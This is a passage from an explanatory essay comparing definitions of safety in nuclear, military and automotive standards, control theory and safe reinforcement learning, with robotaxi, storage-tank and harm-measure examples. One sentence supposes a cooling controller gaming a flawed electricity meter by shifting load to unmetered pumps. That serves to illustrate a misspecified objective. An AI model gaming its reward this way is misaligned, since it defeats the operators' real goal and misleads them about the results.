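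The wording differs even within one industry. Electropedia's definition of *nuclear safety* (2014), adapted from the IAEA's, has "or mitigation" where the quoted version has "and mitigation", and it omits "undue". Taken literally, the first change would let a plant that never prevented an accident count as safe if it always mitigated the consequences well. The second would make a worker's small, permitted dose of radiation count as a safety failure. Probably nobody runs a reactor differently because of either change. The main purpose of the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) is to keep such terms consistent within the agency's own standards and guidance, which would be unnecessary if engineers could rely on a common meaning.

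The computer-security glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, lists both the military definition of safety and one from a software standard that has the "under defined conditions" wording. A system that is harmless in its defined conditions but deadly outside them is safe under the software definition and unsafe under the military one.

### How much risk is too much?

By the wording of the military definition, no loaded rifle is safe, because it can cause death. The Department of Defense still buys rifles because its decisions depend on *acceptable risk*, which the standard defines separately. Engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability, then reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance permit. An official with the necessary authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Engineers can grade a hazard "eliminated" only if the designers have removed it altogether,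 regardless of any training, warnings or protective equipment.

The military standard's procedure makes it much more like the others than its definition suggests. In practice, engineers in all these fields accept some risk, and the important difference is how they decide how much is acceptable. ISO 26262 refers to society's moral concepts, the military standard leaves the decision to an official, and UL 4600 relies on an argument that the manufacturer writes and others can examine.

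They also have to decide which risks to add together. Koopman and Widen observe that car makers usually check hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the risk of the whole vehicle. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding the risks up. Suppose a vehicle has 50 separate hazards, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing someone in a year. Every hazard meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 per hazard, but the total risk is about 1 in 4,000, which exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole vehicle.

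Some companies instead use a *positive risk balance*, which counts a driverless car as safe enough if it causes less total harm than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen name this as the main criterion in the public safety claims of Waymo and Cruise, two robotaxi companies. They object that a lower total can hide a shift of harm from one group to another. For example, if a country had 1,000 road deaths a year, 200 of them pedestrians, new vehicles that cut the total to 500 would have a positive risk balance even if pedestrian deaths doubled to 400.

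The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, looks for breaches of specific standards and for patterns of losses that it can connect with a defect. It has not historically used a net balance either. One recall involved a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen think that people would have seen this automated lawbreaking as an unreasonable risk even if a study had shown that it reduced rear-end collisions.

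Comparisons of safety also depend on the unit, as with the reactor's limit of 0.1 per cent. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on system safety, defines risk as the expected value of harm and safety as its "contrary", so safety rises as risk falls. It puts the chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 per year, and the chance of dying in an airliner, from an older study of one group of airlines, at about 1 in 4.5 million per flight. The two risks are equal for someone who takes 300 flights a year, so whether flying is safer than driving for a particular person depends on how often they fly. The chapter also allows risk to be a list of separate harms, such as deaths, money and polluted land, without a common scale. If one system kills fewer people and another pollutes less land, it may then be impossible to rank them by safety.

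### What researchers mean by it

In control theory, "safe" describes a state relative to a set of permitted states that someone has chosen. The carriage on its track is safe if it can stay within its limits, whatever the reason for those limits. The definition doesn't have to include probability or severity. A drone leaves the safe set whether it brushes the ceiling or crashes into it.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions of safety. Two come from general reference works and concern protection from danger. The other three were written for learning programs. Under the first, people label states as safe or unsafe, and the program is safe if it never reaches an unsafe one. This is close to what control theorists mean by safety. The second requires the program to act, reason and generalise in line with human desires. The third requires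 that the program can get from any state it visits to any other state it visits, so that its mistakes are reversible.

These definitions can disagree about the same robot. A cleaning robot that rolls down a staircase it can't climb fails the reversibility test, even if nothing breaks and nobody labelled the foot of the stairs as unsafe. Another robot knocks hot tea over a child and then returns to the charging point where it started. It passes the same test if its recorded state contains only its own position.

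Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term "safe RL" "heavily overloaded" and find roughly four meanings in the literature: performing consistently in varied conditions, keeping to constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. For example, a data centre's cooling controller could keep every aisle below its temperature limit but be rewarded for lowering the reading on an electricity meter that misses half the pumps. It would meet the constraints but have the wrong objective, and might move the load onto the unmetered pumps without saving electricity. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include all four meanings in their working definition, and add that every real application needs a means of human intervention, though this alone does not make a program safe.

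Programmers use *type safety* to describe a property of a language or program. A type-safe language prevents operations on the wrong kind of data, such as dividing a number by a name. This property has little to do with harm. A program can pass every type check and still instruct an insulin pump to deliver 10 units instead of 1, because both are numbers.

Many machine learning researchers use "safety" to mean resistance to attack, which engineers of critical systems usually call *security*. Zhao cites a short rule from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. The rule is useful but incomplete, as Zhao acknowledges. It would make a transistor's safe operating area a matter of security, because a voltage from outside destroys the device, but engineers normally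 speak of security only when there is an attacker or other misuse.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which makes the distinction hard to keep. Zhao argues that this leads reviewers to miss problems. Suppose the safety case for a driverless car claims that the maker has dealt with every dangerous situation it identified, but an attacker could install a false software update that changes how the car recognises objects. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may recheck the list of dangerous situations and never ask how the car verifies its updates. Zhao proposes a separate Chinese word for security, partly so that engineers can describe how a failure of one leads to a failure of the other. The British government distinguished between the English words in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused its work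 on national security and criminal misuse.

### The workshop of February 2025

On 26 February 2025, about 80 people met at the University of Pennsylvania to discuss how to make AI systems safe. Many held grants from a US National Science Foundation safety programme, and most of those grant holders came from control theory, robotics and related fields, or from *formal methods*, the use of mathematical proof to check designs. The organisers also invited researchers in machine-learning theory and language processing. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

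One of four working groups worked on defining safety and concluded that "there does not exist one concise definition". It sorted the meanings participants had proposed into three categories.

- *Safety with respect to system states* covers the control theorists' safe sets, rules in temporal logic and measures such as miles driven without an accident. It ranges from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen".
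- *Safety with respect to adversaries* is resistance to attack.
- *Safety with respect to people* concerns those who use a system or live with it. A system in this group is safe if it can explain its reasoning, what it is going to do and where its abilities end.

The third group is the furthest from the industrial standards. The participants noted that people may perceive a system as unsafe even if it meets the other definitions, and proposed that a model should count as unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. The second point matters in practice because a model that recognises sick patients by a mark one hospital's scanner leaves on its images will fail at hospitals where the images lack that mark. The case for counting perception is weaker, since people can also feel safe around a dangerous machine.

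According to Alur and colleagues, the participants agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. One bad driver does less harm than a fleet of vehicles whose shared software causes the same error in all of them. The meaning of safety also varies with the type of system. It can mean type safety in programming languages, "no hallucinations" in text generators, and collision avoidance in aircraft.

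Only the last of these examples needs more than one definition of safety. Spilled water is more dangerous in the home because someone frail may slip on it, and the fleet does more harm because it is larger. Any definition based on probability and severity already covers both differences. But adjusting probability or severity can't turn collision avoidance into type safety.

The workshop is good evidence that specialists in the subject use the word "safety" in different ways, but it can't show how often those differences would lead them to opposite conclusions about a real system. It was a discussion in which nobody gave the participants a common set of cases to judge, and the report doesn't include a count of how many favoured each meaning. Nearly all the participants worked at American universities or for the NSF, and the list includes no one from a car maker, a hospital or a safety regulator.

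### A robotaxi in front of a fire engine

We can compare these definitions by applying them to a single case. A robotaxi can't interpret a scene, so it stops in its lane, as its designers intended, to avoid hitting anything. A fire engine on its way to a call is stuck behind it for several minutes.

Cases like this have happened repeatedly in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports from the city's emergency responders of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. At least one of these incidents was a collision with a fire engine rather than a stop in a lane. Eleven of the 74 occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country. Nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had harmed a person.

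Many of the differences between the definitions don't matter here. "Freedom from" and "absence of" mean the same thing. "Unreasonable", "not tolerable" and "not acceptable" all leave someone to decide how much risk is too much, and the same person would decide the same way under each wording. It also hardly matters whether safety is defined as an "expectation" or a "degree", because an engineer who expects no danger from a vehicle would also say it has a high degree of safety.

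Requiring a malfunction does change the result. The robotaxi did what its designers intended, so under ISO 26262 there is no malfunctioning behaviour, hence no hazard, and the stop does not make the vehicle unsafe. If a broken sensor had caused the same stop, the standard would apply. ISO 21448 fills part of this gap because it covers the shortcomings of a vehicle that has not malfunctioned, such as an inability to understand a street scene. The engineers would still have to accept that standing still can be hazardous, and Koopman and Widen think the standard generally assumes losses will come from crashes.

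The definitions also cover different kinds of harm. Suppose the delay lets an empty warehouse burn down. Losing the building is a safety matter under UL 4600, the ISO/IEC guide and the military standard, but not under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, which cover only harm to people. If the delay only wastes 20 minutes of a fire crew's time, AIChE's "economics" might cover it, but the other definitions probably would not. The IAEA's definition doesn't apply to any of these outcomes, because a robotaxi involves no radiation.

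Under most definitions, whether a delay that endangers a patient counts as safe depends on the size of the risk, and the San Francisco reports provide little evidence of how large that risk is. If 1 blocked call in 500 led to a death, there would still be an 86 per cent chance of no deaths in 74 incidents. Even if we knew that all 74 had been harmless, and treated them as independent trials, we could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 25 such incidents cause harm. We don't know that they were harmless, because to show that a delay killed someone, a doctor would have to establish that the patient would have lived if the crew had arrived a few minutes earlier.

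As worded, the military definition requires no estimate. A blocked fire engine can cause death, so the vehicle is not free from such conditions and is unsafe. The standard's grading procedure can also give the same risk two different grades, because it describes each level of probability both for a single item and for a whole fleet. Suppose each robotaxi has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death in this way during its working life. For one vehicle, that is "unlikely, but possible", which with a fatal outcome makes the risk "serious". In a fleet of 100,000 vehicles, it would happen about ten times, which fits the fleet description "will occur several times" and makes the risk "high".

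With either grade, a *user representative* would have to formally agree before an official could accept the risk. For tests, the user representative is the command or agency responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. This military rule doesn't apply to robotaxi companies, but the nearest equivalent in a city trial would be to require the fire department's consent.

When a definition of safety depends on stated conditions, the company can exclude a hazard by leaving it out of those conditions. Under AIChE's definition, the stop is unsafe if the "defined conditions" include fire engines, because it leads to a state in which human life is in danger. But a company could define its conditions as streets without emergency vehicles, and the definition would then not cover the stop. UL 4600 leaves a similar choice to whoever writes the safety case, although it lists many unusual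 situations for them to consider. Koopman and Widen's safety case is not restricted to a given environment, so it would cover the stop even then, and they would also count wider harms to society.

In ISO 25010, one component of safety is *fail safe*, the degree to which a product can put itself into a safe operating mode or return to a safe condition after a failure. A car that stops when it cannot determine how to proceed would probably score well on this component, but the same stop makes it less safe under the standard's main definition, because it endangers the people waiting for the fire engine. The workshop's participants warned more generally that planning for exaggerated worst cases can make a system overly cautious and therefore less safe.

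In the control theorists' sense, the stopped robotaxi is safe if the set contains only limits on speed, lane position and distance from other objects, because it can stay within them indefinitely. The stop becomes unsafe only if the designer adds the fire engine's position to the state and limits how long the robotaxi may block it. Because the car can drive away, the stop is also reversible unless the state includes the fire. The stop fails the definition based on human desires, because people don't want a car to block a fire engine.

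Resistance to attack is relevant only if someone provoked the stop. If a prankster had put a traffic cone on the bonnet to confuse the sensors, the robotaxi would also have failed on security, though it would have blocked the fire engine either way. The test of human intervention depends on whether a firefighter at the scene has any means of moving the car, a detail that none of the eight standard definitions mentions.

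## Could one formal definition of safety cover every system?

The best candidate for a universal definition is the control theorists' formula, which fits on one line. A system is safe if

x(t) ∈ S at every time t,

where x(t) is its state and S is the set of safe states. With enough variables in the state, the formula covers almost every example so far. A timer turns a rule about duration into a limit, and a wet road or a patient's response to insulin can be a variable too. In *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026), the most generic view of safety likewise sorts states into safe and unsafe. Reachability analysis fits this view, and so does survivability analysis, in which engineers look for the number of failures a network can take before it stops working.

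However, the formula does not specify S. If S contains every state, every system counts as safe. The Spanish grid counts as safe on the day of the blackout if S includes every state it went through that day, and as unsafe on an uneventful day if S excludes even one of the states it went through. A universal definition would also need a rule for choosing S that works for every system.

### Two tanks with the same equations

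Suppose two factories have identical tanks, each 3 m high with a base of 10 m². Around each tank is a low wall that can hold 15 m³ of leaked liquid, half of what a full tank contains. One tank holds water, and the other holds a toxic liquid with the same density and viscosity. In both, the level L follows

dL/dt = (q_in − q_out) / 10,

where L is in metres and the flows in and out are in cubic metres per hour.

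The owner can fill the water tank to the brim, because if it splits, any water that runs over the wall will go into a drain and do no harm. The owner should fill the toxic tank no higher than 1.5 m, so that the wall can contain everything if the tank splits.

Suppose a rule F calculates the safe set from the equations f alone, so that S = F(f). The two tanks have the same equations, so F gives them the same set. But their correct safe sets are different, so F must be wrong for at least one tank.

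F could always use the stricter limit, which would waste half of the water tank but hurt nobody. Now suppose the water tank supplies the factory's fire sprinklers, which need at least 2 m of water. The safe levels are then 2 to 3 m for the water and 0 to 1.5 m for the toxic liquid, so no level is safe in both tanks.

### Who supplies the harm?

The obvious reply is that the equations left out the difference that matters. If an engineer adds the liquid's toxicity, the people nearby and the sprinklers to the model, the tanks no longer have the same description, and one rule can give each its own limits. Write H(x) for the harm we should expect from running the system in state x, and θ for the most harm allowed. The rule is then

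S = { x : H(x) ≤ θ }.

This reply is correct. The two tanks rule out only definitions based on the dynamics alone. But someone now has to supply H and θ. Suppose a tank like the toxic one splits once in 1,000 years on average, and each cubic metre that gets past the wall makes two people ill. At levels above 1.5 m, the expected number of illnesses a year is

H(L) = 0.001 × 2 × (10L − 15).

| Illnesses allowed per year (θ) | Highest permitted level |
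|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 m |
| 0.01 | 2 m |
| 0.03 | 3 m |

Engineers can estimate how often tanks split from records of similar tanks, and doctors can estimate the number of illnesses. But neither can determine by measurement whether one illness per century is acceptable.

H also depends on which harms we choose to count, and this version counts only sick people. If the liquid killed fish in a nearby stream but never hurt a person, H would be zero at every level, and the owner could fill the tank to the brim. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) calls this the question "safe against what?" and uses bridges as an example. We hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses. People also climb the arches and fall, drop objects on passing ships, and jump off to kill themselves, but designers have not traditionally had to prevent most of this. We can't calculate from the strength of the steel whether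 a bridge without a high fence is unsafe.

According to *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science*, safety for a society combines a reproducible assessment of risk with a social consensus on how much risk is intolerable. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) put deaths in motor vehicles at hundreds of thousands a year and deaths in commercial aircraft at tens, and conclude that public acceptance of safety levels is subjective. The totals alone are weak evidence, since people make far more journeys by road.

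Professions can also differ in what they mean by risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that engineering standards refer to a probability of harm, which suggests engineers accept that complex systems will sometimes fail. The review also cites a German legal definition of risk as harm that is theoretically possible but practically unlikely, which points to a more absolute idea of safety. So an engineer and a lawyer could agree to keep "risk" acceptable while having different values of θ in mind.

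A universal definition could set θ to "whatever society accepts", much as ISO 26262 does, but someone would still have to find out what society accepts for each system. Acceptance also depends on benefits. A patient who will otherwise die may accept an operation with a one in five chance of killing her, but few people would call it safe.

If we treat safety as a matter of degree, we can compare levels without a threshold. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use "safe" in its comparative form, which is evidence against treating it as all-or-nothing. With the H above, the toxic tank is safer at 1.8 m than at 2.2 m, whatever θ is. But this ranking still depends on H, and an inspector who has to approve or forbid a level still needs θ.

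### Where does the system end?

To use the formula, someone must also decide which system x describes. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisations around it, rather than of its separate parts. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her lesson that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A pump that fills the toxic tank to exactly 3 m every time is reliable but dangerous. A pump that often fails to start is harmless at that tank, but the same fault in the sprinkler tank's pump could leave the factory without water during a fire.

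Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose a tank of bleach and a tank of acid share a drain. Either tank can safely empty into it alone, but if both empty at the same time, they produce chlorine gas. Let S₁ and S₂ be the safe sets of the separate tanks. The safe set of the pair is smaller than S₁ × S₂, the set of all combinations of a safe state of one tank with a safe state of the other. Someone who inspected only one tank could not tell which combinations to remove.

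Dobbe's example is a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla running on "Autopilot" drove into a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the automation was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path and could not do so. The design also let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The danger came from the combination of a car that could not recognise the truck and a driver who relied on it too much. Dobbe suggests two kinds of constraint. One would prevent long periods of inattention, and the other would either make crossing trucks detectable or restrict the vision system to situations where its mistakes can't create a hazard.

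Sometimes the relevant state includes the lives of people far from the machine. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and a system that classified people by risk played a part. Many families fell into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers' model should have included what a wrong classification does to a family's finances and health. A limit on the classifier's error rate alone would not have covered these effects.

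*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the stronger claim that statements about a component's safety are artificial without a context of use. This goes a little too far. A manufacturer can certify that a valve opens at a certain pressure, and engineers can rely on that certificate in a safety argument, although whether the valve makes a plant safer does depend on the plant.

The formula can accommodate this objection, because x may include both tanks, the driver's attention and a family's debts. In practice, though, nobody has equations for how an official will act on a fraud score, so a computer can't calculate an invariant set for the whole system. Designers also have to decide where to draw the boundary. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Dobbe infers from this that the boundary should include the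 conditions over which designers have some control. This advice works for any system, but someone still has to decide what counts as a loss.

Dobbe also describes four conditions for controlling a system safely. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. These conditions apply to both a thermostat and a tax office. The last three help an engineer find out why a controller might fail to enforce a constraint, but none of them determines what the constraint should be.

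### Worst cases, probabilities and constraints

Even people who agree on the harm and the boundary can use different tests for safety. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, a safety claim covers all the foreseen states of a system and its environment, whereas the goal of risk management is only to keep the probability of loss below a tolerable level. Koopman and Widen would also set limits on things other than total risk.

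Suppose a town applies each kind of test to the toxic tank. It allows at most 0.01 expected illnesses a year and requires a working leak alarm.

| Test | Level 2 m, alarm working | Level 1.4 m, alarm disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| No illness after any foreseen failure | Unsafe | Safe |
| At most 0.01 expected illnesses a year | Safe | Safe |
| At most 0.01 expected illnesses a year, and a working alarm | Safe | Unsafe |

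If both tests use the same list of failures, a tank that passes the worst-case test always passes the probabilistic one, because its expected number of illnesses is zero. But, as with the LHC's relief discs, the worst-case test covers only the failures on the list. *Unsafe at any AUC* accepts this limit and holds that evidence can refute a safety claim but never establish it absolutely.

Koopman and Widen propose a definition that can include all three tests. A system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on another aspect of the system. For driverless cars, one constraint might cap total deaths and another might forbid any increase in deaths within a particular group, such as pedestrians. A car that reduced total deaths but killed more pedestrians would then fail.

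They also redefine risk, replacing severity with the importance of the consequences to stakeholders and counting patterns of losses as well as single losses. Twenty minor incidents spread across a city may then matter less than twenty in one poor district. Losses can also include damage to the system itself.

Under this definition, good performance on one constraint can't make up for breaking another. Developers also have to identify who might suffer a loss to know whose constraints to meet. But the definition doesn't specify who qualifies as a stakeholder or what to do when constraints conflict. Suppose the toxic liquid is a disinfectant, and a hospital wants the factory to keep at least 2 m in reserve, while the neighbours insist on at most 1.5 m. No level meets both constraints, so the parties have to negotiate or build another tank.

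Koopman and Widen advise against using "safe" on its own, because their constraints also determine who must find the safety acceptable. They present the definitions as the start of a discussion. They want to change the standards' wording, not just its interpretation, partly because companies have an incentive to read a definition in whatever way makes compliance cheapest.

### Harm, risk and uncertainty

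Varshney and Alemzadeh use a more ambitious general definition from the philosopher Niklas Möller and his colleagues, who define safety as the reduction or minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when we know the probabilities. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge that someone could obtain in principle, though doing so may be impractical.

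Hansson uses lifeboats to argue that safety should account for uncertainty. The builders of the *Titanic* believed it could not sink and gave it lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines that a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and that money could save many more people elsewhere. He thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result could be disastrous.

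Someone who thinks that probabilities can capture every kind of uncertainty could add the chance of a mistake to the calculation. Suppose the analysis gives a one in a billion chance of sinking per voyage, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The combined chance is

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

about 100 times the original estimate, and a cost of $1,000 million per life saved falls to about $10 million. But if the chance of a bad mistake is only 1 in 100,000, the cost falls only to about $500 million. The decision then depends mainly on a number that the engineers have guessed. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong, and this example supports him.

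Hansson finds the same concern in ordinary engineering practice. Builders make a bridge stronger than its expected load requires, partly to allow for variation in loads and materials, which statistics can often describe. They also want protection against errors in their theory, unknown kinds of failure and human mistakes, for which they have no good probabilities. Sweden's plan for storing nuclear waste puts copper canisters inside a layer of clay, deep in rock. Hansson writes that not all of these barriers would be necessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, but the clay may help if the copper fails for a reason nobody considered. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making*, likewise concludes that a definition based on risk alone cannot fully explain such practices.

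The practices are weaker evidence about what "safety" means. An engineer may think that safety is a low chance of harm, and add a barrier because he knows his estimate could be wrong. We can also keep safety as the opposite of risk if we define risk broadly enough. The review of automated driving cites "effect of uncertainty on objectives" as the most general definition of risk. That definition includes uncertainty, so this part of the disagreement is about the word "risk" and may not affect precautions such as the number of lifeboats on the ship.

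Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable, because every assessment of risk in a real system is an estimate that depends on incomplete knowledge. He proposes an *intersubjective* concept as the closest we can get to an objective one.

The definition based on harm, risk and uncertainty specifies what to reduce, but not how much of one is worth trading for another. Suppose long records of steel tanks show one leak per 1,000 years of use, and short tests of a new plastic tank suggest one per 5,000. The plastic tank has a lower estimated risk but greater uncertainty. An engineer who wants to reduce both can't rank the tanks without deciding how much weight to give each, and must also decide which leaks are severe enough to count as harm.

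Varshney (2016) applies the definition to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. Machine-learning programs usually choose a model by minimising its average error on known examples. Varshney argues that this addresses risk but not uncertainty, because the examples may come from a different population than the one the model will be used on, or include too few rare cases. Even an accurate average is a poor guide to how a medical model will perform on only a handful of patients.

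One remedy is to compare a model with the best possible model in each setting it might meet. If R(h, s) is the expected error of model h in setting s, and R*(s) is the lowest possible error there, the program looks for the model with the smallest value of

max over s of R(h, s) / R*(s).

In this invented example, a hospital model may be used in either of two hospitals, but 90 per cent of the training examples come from hospital 1.

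| | Error in hospital 1 | Error in hospital 2 | Average error on the examples | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2% | 4% | | |
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 3.0% | 3 |
| Model B | 3% | 5% | 3.2% | 1.5 |

Model A is better by the average, and model B is better by the ratio. If a doctor doesn't know where the model will be used, B is probably the better choice. But the method protects only against the settings the designers listed, and people still have to decide how bad each error is.

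Varshney shows how much the severity of an outcome depends on whose interests count. A loan applicant wants approval whether or not she is likely to repay. The lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay, and society may want equal treatment of different groups. The lender's view matches the usual way of scoring errors, but the others don't. Varshney also classifies choosing a web portal's top news story as harmless and approving loans as potentially harmful. Someone who thinks news can do serious damage would reject that classification, even if they agreed with him about how the software works.

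### A safety property without harm

Computer scientists have a precise definition that applies to any system, but it defines something narrower. A *run* is an endless sequence of states, and a rule is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps and nothing later can repair the breach. "The toxic tank never rises above 1.5 m" is a safety property, because one reading of 1.6 m breaks it permanently. "The sprinkler tank is eventually refilled" isn't one, because it has no definite moment of breach, like the chemical vessel's rule without a deadline.

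The definition helps programmers choose a method of proof, since they can prove a safety property by showing that no step leads from a permitted history to a forbidden one. But the definition doesn't include harm, so "The indicator light never turns green" is as much a safety property as the limit on the toxic tank. The promise to refill the sprinklers could save lives, but it isn't a safety property.

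A system can also satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. *Safer Systems* opens with an imaginary conversation in which an industrialist wants fewer accidents, or none, and an academic suggests telling the staff to do nothing. The industrialist objects that he also wants production, so his problem is how to make work go well.

Hollnagel (2014), in *Is safety a subject for science?*, argues that we should define safety by what happens when it is present, and that safety science should study situations where nothing goes wrong. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, writes that Hollnagel's account of how engineers now prevent accidents bears little or no resemblance to what they have done for at least 70 years.

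Their dispute about engineering history doesn't settle the formal question. A tank for toxic material never exceeds its maximum level if it stays empty, but an empty sprinkler tank is dangerous. Doing nothing is safe only if the missing service harms nobody. Designers can set a minimum water level for the sprinkler tank, but they first have to know that the factory depends on the water.

### Can mathematics define harm?

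A universal definition of safety would require less input from its users if mathematicians could define harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) starts with a causal model, a set of equations that can also be used to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The paper adds a *utility* for each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a default utility d. Roughly, an action harms a person if it actually causes that person's utility to be lower than d.

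*Counterfactual harm* (Richens and colleagues, 2022) compares the outcome with what would have happened under a default action. Suppose a doctor gives a patient drug A, and the patient's resulting utility is 0.6. Drug B would have led to 0.8, and no treatment to 0.2. The doctor did no harm if the default action is no treatment, but did harm, with a loss of 0.2, if the default is drug B.

Beckers and colleagues don't need a default action, because their test considers every action the doctor could have taken. Drug B was available, so choosing drug A can count as harm, depending on the default utility d. The doctor caused harm if d is 0.7, because the patient's utility of 0.6 is below it, but not if d is 0.5. Richens and colleagues show that in simple cases, with one action, one outcome and no chance involved, the stricter version of this test is the same as checking their own measure against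 every possible default action and then applying a cut-off.

Both definitions distinguish harm from misfortune. If the patient would have ended up at 0.6 whatever the doctor did, the doctor did no harm under either definition. This distinction is useful when an accident has several possible causes. But users have to provide the causal model, the utilities, and a default action or default utility. For the toxic tank, the default could be a field with no factory, or a factory that keeps its tank at 1.5 m. If fumes escape at every level and make a neighbour ill, the company has harmed him compared with the field, but not compared with the other factory, which would also have made him ill.

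### What a common form is good for

None of these arguments rules out every kind of definition. The two-tank example proves only that dynamics alone can't determine S, and the other arguments show that particular definitions leave choices to their users. A definition that covers every system could even exist in a trivial sense, as a list of every possible system, with the people around it and everything they value, and the correct safe set beside each entry. Nobody could compile this list, and people would disagree about many of the entries. A shorter rule might reproduce part of it but would still need information about harm that physics does not provide.

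Definitions of safety can therefore share a form even when their content differs, and the shared form is still useful. S has to be specified for each system, but software can then calculate with it. Suppose a pump adds 6 m³ an hour to either of the original tanks, so the level rises by 1 cm a minute, and the inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close. If the maximum level is 1.5 m, the program calculates that the operator should start closing the valve at 1.45 m. If the maximum is 3 m, the result is 2.95 m. The same program works for both liquids, so correcting an error in it makes both tanks safer.

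A common form also makes some comparisons possible. If two factories store the same toxic liquid and both report expected illnesses per year, a regulator can tell that 0.01 is better than 0.03. If one reports illnesses and the other dead fish, the regulator can see that the two aren't comparable and ask for the missing figures.

People can also use the form to find what they have left out, as a list of input restrictions might have helped Ariane 5's engineers do. An engineer who fills in only the water tank's maximum level will see no danger, since an overflow does no harm. If the engineer also has to fill in what happens at the minimum level, they must find out who uses the water, and will probably discover the sprinklers.
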